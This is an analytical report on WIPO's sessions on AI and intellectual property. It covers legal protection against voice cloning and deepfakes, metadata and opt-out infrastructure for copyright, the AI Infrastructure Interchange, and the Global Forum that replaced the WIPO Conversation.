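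American law treats this mostly as a property matter. Faber (2025), in *The Right of Publicity*, defined that right as control over the commercial use of an identifiable aspect of one's persona. Twenty-five states have it in their statutes. The singer has to show that people can identify her and that the use is likely to damage the commercial value of her persona. She could probably show both for the advertisement.

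In *Practical Considerations in a New IP Right*, Sheffner (2025), a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, which represents the large film studios, explained that publicity laws generally cover advertising and merchandise but exempt expressive works such as films and songs. Tennessee addressed part of this gap in 2024 with its ELVIS Act, which covers simulated voices and makes suppliers liable for tools whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised likenesses.

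How much privacy law protects the singer depends on how the producer made the clone. In the EU, a recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data, so the producer needs a lawful basis for training on it. Catallozzi also cited the 2014 *Google Spain* ruling, under which people can ask a search engine to remove certain links about them. But EU data protection law does not cover the dead, and it helps the singer less if the producer trained the model on a hired impersonator's voice.

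Consumer and unfair competition law mainly protect the public from deception. They cover a drink advertisement that uses a clone of a woman's voice if it suggests that she endorses the drink. A clear notice that the voice is artificial and that she has no connection with the product may be enough to defeat the claim, although she may object to the clone just as much. New York's rules on replicas of dead performers have a similar weakness, because a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits is a defence for some uses.

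### The same voice under IP law

Copyright protects the singer's songs and recordings but not her voice, because a voice is not a work. The producer may have infringed copyright when he copied her albums for training, though the law is unsettled, and any claim may belong to her record company. His new song takes no words, melody or recorded sound from her. If he had made the clone sing one of her hits, the owner of that composition could have sued.

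Some panellists hoped that performers' rights under WIPO's 2012 Beijing Treaty would help. The treaty gives performers rights over the copying and online release of their audiovisual performances, and lets them object to distortions that harm their reputation. Another WIPO treaty, from 1996, covers sound recordings. The singer may have a claim if the producer alters her music video so that she appears to sing his words, but an entirely new video generated by him contains no performance of hers that the treaty could protect.

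Pavis called performers' rights "the best and worst framework". They are international, cover both money and reputation, and do not depend on a particular technology. But they apply to a recording and not to the performance in it, so they do not cover imitations. Pavis wanted lawmakers to extend them explicitly to replicas, and pointed out that they had already changed once, for sound and film.

### Contracts, platforms and courts

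Cloning a singer with her consent creates other problems. Pavis explained that cloning produces data about a person's likeness, a model adapted to that person, and the finished outputs. Performers rarely control the model or know that it exists. A singer who licenses one song may therefore give the studio a model that can sing anything in her voice. It is also unclear whether an old contract that transferred all rights forever covers uses that nobody foresaw when it was signed.

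The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA negotiated rules on digital replicas in 2023. Sheffner summarised their principles as consent, compensation and control. The rules distinguish replicas made as part of an actor's employment from replicas that a studio creates independently. Studios don't need consent to use independently created replicas in satire, commentary or biographical works. If a studio wants to use a wholly synthetic performer instead of a human union member, it must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. Pavis welcomed the unions' help but noted that their reach is limited.

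Courts in some countries have gone further. WIPO mentioned Indian rulings against voice cloning without naming them. One is almost certainly the Bombay High Court's July 2024 order for the singer Arijit Singh. The court treated AI tools that let users sing in his voice as a violation of his personality rights, and it made a similar order for the singer Asha Bhosle in 2025. Both orders were interim, so they protect the singers until trial but do not finally settle the law.

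In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court held that owning the copyright in a voice actor's recordings did not include a right to clone her voice. The company that owned the copyright had let another firm use the recordings to build a text-to-speech product. China's Civil Code protects a person's voice similarly to their image, which is probably part of what WIPO meant by China's "digital personal right". China has also required providers to label AI-generated content since September 2025.

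### A new right or the wrong tool

The final panel considered whether lawmakers should create a separate IP right in digital replicas. Sheffner supported one because existing American laws exempt expressive works, including films in which a replica acts. Faber disagreed because he thought the right of publicity was flexible enough to need no "AI amendment". Yet the laws he presented from Tennessee and New York are such amendments, and legislators there evidently saw gaps. Faber also represents the estates of famous people, which profit from the existing right.

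In *U.S. Publicity Rights*, Alexander Cuntz (2025), who heads WIPO's Creative Economy Section, compared dead American celebrities with and without publicity rights, using differences between state laws and changes in them. Without such rights, celebrities' search visibility was 15 percent lower. Rights holders also turned to other tools, tripling trademark registrations and sending sixteen times as many copyright takedown notices. Results for more direct measures of sales were inconclusive. The study suggests that publicity rights matter to estates, but it does not show that the public gains from them, or that a similar right would help a teenager whose classmates have made a deepfake of her.

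One argument against using IP to protect a person's face or voice is that copyright rewards people for creating something, and nobody creates their own face. Catallozzi contrasted personality rights, which protect dignity, with the American right of publicity, which concerns commercial value. Property can also be sold, so a young singer who needs a record deal may sign away the right to her voice, which the record company could then enforce against her. Victims of fraud or sexual deepfakes need the material removed and the perpetrators prosecuted more than they need a right they can license. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent and doesn't create an IP right, but it doesn't help singers whose voices are cloned.

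The objection about sale is serious, but a statute can address it by restricting contracts. Lawmakers can design such a right in very different ways, as the American and Danish bills show.

### The American and Danish bills

The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over highly realistic, computer-generated versions of a person's voice or appearance, but not over cartoons. The right would last for 70 years after death. The bill would also limit how people can license or transfer the right, and set up a procedure for removing replicas from platforms. News reports, documentaries, biographical films, criticism and parody would not need consent, which matters to the studios that Sheffner represents. OpenAI, Google and SAG-AFTRA also support the bill. Faber mainly objected that it would partly override state law and might undermine the laws Tennessee and New York had just passed.

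Senators introduced the bill in July 2024, and it was reintroduced in April 2025. The bill's supporters were still negotiating the takedown rules when the twelfth session met. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

Denmark chose to amend its Copyright Act. The amendment presented in *Copyright extension* (Teilmann-Lock, 2025) would ban anyone from publishing a realistic digital imitation of a person's physical characteristics without consent. The ban would last until 50 years after the person's death and would also protect foreigners. A second provision would cover imitations of artistic performances, the gap Pavis had identified. Satire, parody and social criticism would stay lawful unless the imitation is misinformation that could cause serious harm to others. The cloned singer would have a claim in Denmark over both the song and the advertisement,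 whether or not anyone had been misled.

According to the explanatory notes, the purpose is to give anyone a clear legal basis for having imitations removed from platforms. Teilmann-Lock, who teaches at Copenhagen Business School, agreed that the need was urgent but questioned whether this was copyright subject matter and whether the police and courts had the capacity to enforce it. She also described a Dutch idea for a similar right lasting 70 years after death.

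WIPO's report of the session called the Danish text a "recent copyright amendment", but it was only a proposal. The government first planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026. By June the date was 1 July, according to the European Commission's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). In October the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, brought forward a bill that she hoped would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) noted that the bill still needed parliament's approval. On 7 December a lawyer's sponsored article, *Denmark's unique deepfake law* (Olson, 2026), referred to a "new deepfake regime", but that wording alone does not establish that parliament has passed the bill.

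### The "Geneva Guidelines"

Seemantani Sharma, a lawyer at the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union, thought the debate paid too much attention to copyright. In *Synthetic Media, Copyright, and Public Trust*, delivered from the floor, she called synthetic media an issue of "societal infrastructure", because people need to be able to trust public information. She warned that if policy fails to keep up, legal uncertainty could discourage creative companies from using the technology, and misinformation could undermine democracies and markets.

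She proposed that WIPO lead work on non-binding "Geneva Guidelines". These would encourage common standards for labelling and watermarking, clarify ownership and licensing models across countries, and help small firms and start-ups innovate. Governments could adopt the parts they liked without signing a treaty, and WIPO could avoid the years of negotiation a treaty usually takes.

The proposal is most convincing on labelling, where companies benefit from using the same standard even if no law requires it. Ownership is harder, because guidelines cannot settle who owns a picture that is protected in China but not in the United States. Guidelines would also do little for the singer. A label would tell listeners that the voice is artificial, but she would still need a law that lets her have the song removed.

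## Copyright infrastructure and what followed from the sessions

The eleventh session, on 23 and 24 April 2025, dealt with the systems that let computers identify whose work they are handling. Labels, licences and payments all depend on this identification. Of all the sessions, this one is the most closely connected to the AI Infrastructure Interchange, which WIPO set up later.

### What copyright infrastructure is

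WIPO defines copyright infrastructure as the generally unseen organisations, processes and technical means that put copyright law into practice. It does not include data centres or computing power. In the opening presentation, *Copyright Infrastructure* (2025), Anna Vuopala, an adviser at Finland's Ministry of Education and Culture, used an example from music to explain why this infrastructure matters.

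When Spotify streams a song, it owes money to the songwriter as well as to the owner of the recording. Recordings and compositions have separate standard codes. If the composition has no code, or the songwriter is missing from the database that collecting societies share, nobody can pass on the money, and it stays in what the industry calls the "black box". The Mechanical Licensing Collective, an American body, has partly solved the problem, but Vuopala said that about a billion dollars still had not reached its owners.

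A central register would help, but none exists, because copyright arises automatically when someone creates a work. Collecting societies, libraries and technology companies hold several hundred partial databases around the world, and Vuopala said none was complete or up to date. Each industry also developed its own identification codes, such as the ISBN for books. Actors, scriptwriters and choreographers had largely been outside these efforts. People also strip identifying information from files when they copy them. WIPO's 1996 treaties prohibit this, but Vuopala said nobody was dealing with the problem.

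Birgit Clark of Google was next on WIPO's programme, with a case study of YouTube's copyright tools. The best known, Content ID, compares each upload with reference files from rights holders. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video or leave it up and collect the advertising revenue. This works because a single company controls the platform and already has the owner's file. An AI developer that copies material from millions of websites usually has no reference files to compare it with.

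### Finding out what a developer may use

Before training on a work, a developer needs to know the owner's terms as well as the owner's name. Vuopala called this information "rights metadata", which includes any opt-out from text and data mining. She pointed out that books and recordings have international standard identifiers but licences do not, and that computers cannot reliably handle things without a unique identifier.

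A photographer might welcome research on her pictures but want payment for commercial training. The usual opt-out signal is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists the pages automated crawlers should avoid. It applies to the website rather than the picture, so if a newspaper or a fan posts one of her photographs online, crawlers will check the file on the site where it appears.

She could attach her terms to the image itself, but they disappear if someone strips the metadata. A more durable option is a code that software calculates from the content, such as the International Standard Content Code, one of the newer identifiers Vuopala mentioned. Anyone who has the image can recalculate the code and look up the terms in a register. This works only if someone runs the register and checks that the person who entered the terms owns the image, and if developers consult the register.

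Vuopala belongs to the Copyright Infrastructure Task Force, a group of legal, technical and metadata experts from 17 European countries. Staff of the Finnish and Latvian national libraries ran its first project, which tried to record in machine-readable form who created or contributed to something, whether it is a work or some other protected material, and what people may do with it under a licence or an exception. Vuopala wanted to connect existing databases rather than replace them.

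The same information would make very small licences practical. Vuopala mentioned commercial text and data mining as an untapped market, and said that there was now too much new content online to process by hand. Automation makes each licence cheaper to grant, but it does not determine a fair price or whether the developer needs a licence. In its written statement to the session, the authors' confederation CISAC (2025) also stressed how much correct payment depends on identifiers.

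WIPO scheduled a debate on whether opt-outs can work with today's infrastructure. The planned speakers were Andrew Gass, an American lawyer who has defended AI developers, and Ed Newton-Rex, whose organisation Fairly Trained certifies developers that train only on material they have permission to use. The open discussion on the second afternoon had 34 speakers listed for an hour and a half. Many came from companies with a commercial interest in the subject, such as Spawning, which makes opt-out tools, and Human Native, a marketplace for training data. These companies know the technical problems well, but they also profit if governments and publishers come to see the dispute as technical.

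### Labels and other tools for outputs

The panel on outputs was to cover detection, labelling, "unlearning", guardrails and payment. A developer can label an AI-generated picture in two main ways. Metadata in the file can record how the picture was made, but a screenshot doesn't keep it. A watermark is a pattern in the image or sound itself that software can detect and people normally don't notice. It survives more copying than metadata does, but it works only if the developer's model inserts it and the person checking has the right detector. Common standards therefore matter more for labels than for most other tools.

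Unlearning means removing a work's influence from a model without retraining it from scratch. It would help an author who objects after training, but removing every trace of the work is difficult. A guardrail is easier to build and can block requests for a famous cartoon character, for example, but the model still contains what it learned about the character.

The American consultant Bill Rosenblatt was due to speak on interoperability, the ability of systems from different industries and countries to exchange information. WIPO had warned in its notice of the session that inconsistent systems lead to high transaction costs and lost revenue.

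### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Vuopala told the session that from August 2025 the EU AI Act would oblige providers of general-purpose AI models to respect copyright, including opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology. She expected this to require new tools based on identifiers and metadata. Céline Castets-Renard, who helped lead the working group on copyright for the Act's Code of Practice, was to explain the draft of the Code, which companies can use voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act.

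The European Commission published the final Code in July 2025. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to follow robots.txt, take measures against infringing outputs and accept complaints from rights holders. They also promise to respect other machine-readable signals, including metadata attached to a work, if a standards body has adopted them or if they are state of the art and widely used. The Code already covers robots.txt on the photographer's website, but it covers terms attached to her pictures only once their format meets one of those conditions. This gives rights holders a practical reason to want the kind of work Vuopala described.

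### From the session to the Interchange

Vuopala ended her speech by calling for a platform for copyright infrastructure at WIPO. She also hoped that the session would keep to technical solutions and leave changes in the law to the standing committees. WIPO's AI Infrastructure Interchange (AIII), a forum on technical and operational questions about AI and IP, divides the work in the same way.

According to WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange*, a set of questions and answers, insights from the eleventh session "further shaped" the organization's focus on AI-related infrastructure. The same page mentions an earlier series of global webinars on copyright infrastructure between 2021 and 2023.

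The Secretariat, however, had decided on an initiative before it heard the speakers it had invited, though their contributions may have influenced its design. About two weeks before the Conversation session, WIPO's copyright committee, the SCCR, held an information session on generative AI at its 46th meeting. The International Publishers Association reported that Sylvie Forbin, a Deputy Director General of WIPO, closed the information session by telling delegates that WIPO would announce a new infrastructure initiative at the coming Conversation.

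Tang presented the Interchange to the Assemblies of the Member States in July 2025. In the speech, which WIPO's *General Report* (2025) reproduces, he described a forum on digital identifiers and other metadata that would start in December. Barone's *IAF at the 66th Series of Meetings of the WIPO Assemblies* quotes Kevin Fitzgerald of the International Authors Forum, who thought the Interchange could help create licensing frameworks that work across borders and pay authors fairly, although WIPO had promised only an exchange of ideas.

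The launch took place on 17 March 2026, three months late, although Tang later dated it to April. WIPO reported more than 1,700 registrations. Tang compared AI with the railways, which transformed economies once their networks became interoperable, and with music streaming, which grew once the industry built the necessary metadata and rights systems. Speakers from Universal Music, Amazon's cloud business and the Japanese developer Sakana AI took part, as did the musician Imogen Heap, who has built infrastructure tools for artists.

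### The expert network and its first year

Most of the Interchange's work takes place in its Technical Exchange Network. At the launch it had over 90 experts from technology companies, AI developers, rights holders, universities and civil society, along with individual creators. The Secretariat selects members from the applicants and organises the meetings, which are closed to outsiders so that members can speak freely. The working language is English. The experts choose their own topics, with input from Member States.

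For their first task, a mapping exercise, they were to list the tools that each creative industry already has or is developing, and the problems and opportunities that AI creates. Comparing the two lists should show where technical work is possible without first settling a question of policy. That is probably true of a shared format for naming a songwriter, but less clearly true of a field marked "licence required", because governments and courts dispute whether training requires a licence. The network also plans a common vocabulary and a collection of technical papers.

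The Centre on Knowledge Governance's *WIPO Launches Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange* notes that WIPO uses "infrastructure" in a narrow sense. Advocates of "public AI" want AI systems themselves to be public infrastructure, widely accessible and accountable to the people they serve. WIPO uses the term for watermarks, identifiers and similar tools, which help creators opt out or get paid but do not make AI more accessible. The Centre considers these tools most justified for music and for simulated voices and actors, where AI products can compete with the works used to train the AI.

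WIPO moved the Interchange's annual public meeting from 2 October 2026 to 11 November, the day after the first Global Forum. *WIPO’s AIII Meeting* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) is the fullest account, but ChatGPT wrote the analysis, so its details need confirmation from WIPO's recording or documents. According to this account, the network had formed four focus groups, including ones on industry workflows and metadata. Presentations covered gaps in several industries. In scientific publishing, for example, AI systems that used an article may keep repeating its findings after the journal retracts it.

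The account also distinguishes provenance, a record of where a file came from and what happened to it, from training-data attribution, an attempt to measure how much particular training examples contributed to an output. Attribution is much harder, and pay-per-use schemes depend on it. Participants reportedly accepted that technology could not replace consent and legal authorisation. With better metadata, a developer can see that an author refuses training, but not whether the law permits it anyway.

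### The Global Forum replaces the Conversation

WIPO ended the Conversation after the twelfth session and replaced it with the Global Forum on IP and AI, an annual two-day meeting. WIPO's *Global Forum on IP and AI* attributes the change to growing demand, driven by Member States, for more focused discussion of AI. The Conversation was broad and exploratory, while the Forum has standing topics, including new laws, court decisions, authorship and inventorship, and AI inputs and outputs, and can add new ones.

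The change is smaller than this explanation suggests, since every session after the seventh had already been about generative AI. The annual schedule and standing topics are new, and they should make it easier to follow how countries' positions change. WIPO also made a special effort to attract ministers and senior officials. Other frontier technologies now have a separate annual event, and WIPO planned the first, on quantum computing, for autumn 2026.

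In explaining the change, WIPO put the Conversation's total audience at nearly 20,000, well above what its earlier figures add up to.

The first Forum met in Geneva and online on 9 and 10 November 2026. WIPO used its own AI system to interpret the speeches into other languages, and warned in its invitation of delays and unnatural intonation. According to 王 (2026), in *首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛聚焦治理新挑战*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Tang opened by asking what the IP system should protect and encourage in the age of AI. He also asked how it could adapt faster, and how creators, developers and the public could arrive at workable licensing and payment. He wanted to explore practical solutions, including metadata, watermarks and licensing models.

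The discussions covered authorship and inventorship, AI training, the protection of human characteristics such as a person's voice, and the running of the IP system. Participants generally agreed that AI challenges the concepts of author and inventor, and that the system has to find a new balance between incentives, competition, access and the public interest. Almost anyone in the debate could accept the need for a new balance, because the agreement didn't specify which way it should move. Xinhua reported no decision, and the Forum had no power to make one on legal norms, which WIPO says is the role of the standing committees.

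### Guides, webinars and the fate of proposals

WIPO also produced smaller AI policy resources during these years, including the AI Policy Toolkit for governments and the guide *GenAI: Navigating IP*, which helps organisations recognise IP risks when they use generative AI. WIPO does not attribute either to a particular session.

In 2021 Natsume also promised webinars on national data policies and additions to the AI and IP Strategy Clearing House, WIPO's collection of national strategies. WIPO's current overview of its AI work mentions neither the webinars nor the Clearing House, so the results are less well documented than the promises. The webinars from 2021 to 2023 that WIPO mentions in connection with the Interchange were about copyright infrastructure, not national data policies.

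Vuopala's platform is the clearest case of a proposal that became reality, though WIPO was already planning one. At the fifth session, Uganda suggested that IP offices should not each build the same AI tools. In his speech to the 2026 Assemblies, Tang invited offices to develop and share tools with WIPO to reduce duplication (WIPO, 2026). He said WIPO would start with trademark examination and hoped to test a tool with a few countries by mid-2027. He did not mention the fifth session, and any large organisation might have had the same idea.

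WIPO's current list of AI activities includes no counterpart to the more ambitious proposals of 2021, such as WIPO mediation over access to data or a legal category of "life data". The Interchange is a partial counterpart to the "Geneva Guidelines" proposed at the twelfth session. It covers labelling and watermarking, which the guidelines were to include, but it will not set standards, even voluntary ones, or address who owns AI outputs.

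### What the committees did

WIPO credits the Conversation with bringing people together and identifying new issues. In its descriptions of the Forum, the Interchange and its other AI work, it claims no formal result, meaning a treaty text, a recommendation or a committee work item that cites the Conversation.

The committees took up AI for their own reasons. The patent committee received a background paper on patents and emerging technologies in June 2019, three months before the Conversation first met, and has since discussed inventorship and the use of AI in inventing. In the SCCR, the Latin American and Caribbean group proposed work on copyright in the digital environment in 2015 out of concern about how digital services pay authors and performers, and it was still pursuing the subject when generative AI arrived. The Conversation cannot have prompted that proposal, although the sessions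 may have influenced what delegates later said about AI.

In December 2025 the SCCR held another information session on AI, covering transparency, licensing and payment. At the end of the week it also accepted a proposal for a study of how governments approach the relationship between AI training and copyright. This is the closest thing to a formal outcome on the ninth session's subject, although the International Publishers Association, which reported the decision, did not link it to the Conversation. A study does not commit states to anything either, but the SCCR, where they agreed to it, can later negotiate on the basis of its findings.

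### Who sets the direction

In July 2026 Tang compared the four parts of WIPO's AI work to the wheels of a car: the Forum, the Interchange, AI tools for IP offices, and training and legal advice. The Centre on Knowledge Governance's *From AI Policy to AI Infrastructure* objected to the order in which WIPO had introduced them. The Interchange was already operating and the tools were under development, but Member States would not meet in a dedicated forum to discuss the whole programme until November. The Centre asked how states would oversee the work, and how far decisions about metadata and identifiers would influence later policy.

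WIPO says in its published answer that the Interchange does not set policy or legal standards. The experts report once a year at a public meeting, where states can ask questions and suggest topics. Tang promised that the experts' insights would feed into the states' own discussions. WIPO also argues that the private sector usually develops infrastructure because the infrastructure has to fit the way each industry works.

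This answer deals with formal powers, while the Centre is worried about practical influence. If the industry settled on a format that let owners refuse AI training but could not record that the law allows research without permission, software would enforce the refusal everywhere, including in countries with a research exception. A government that wanted its exception to work would then have to persuade companies to change their systems. The Finnish and Latvian project avoided this by including exceptions in its design. The network's experts will discuss in closed meetings whether to do the same, which is partly a political choice.

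The objection about timing is weaker. Tang told Member States about the Interchange eight months before it started, so they had a chance to object. The network began by mapping existing tools rather than building new ones, and the first Forum took place before the experts presented their work at the annual meeting. States can still influence what the network does next, but they will need officials who understand metadata well enough to notice when a technical choice has legal consequences.
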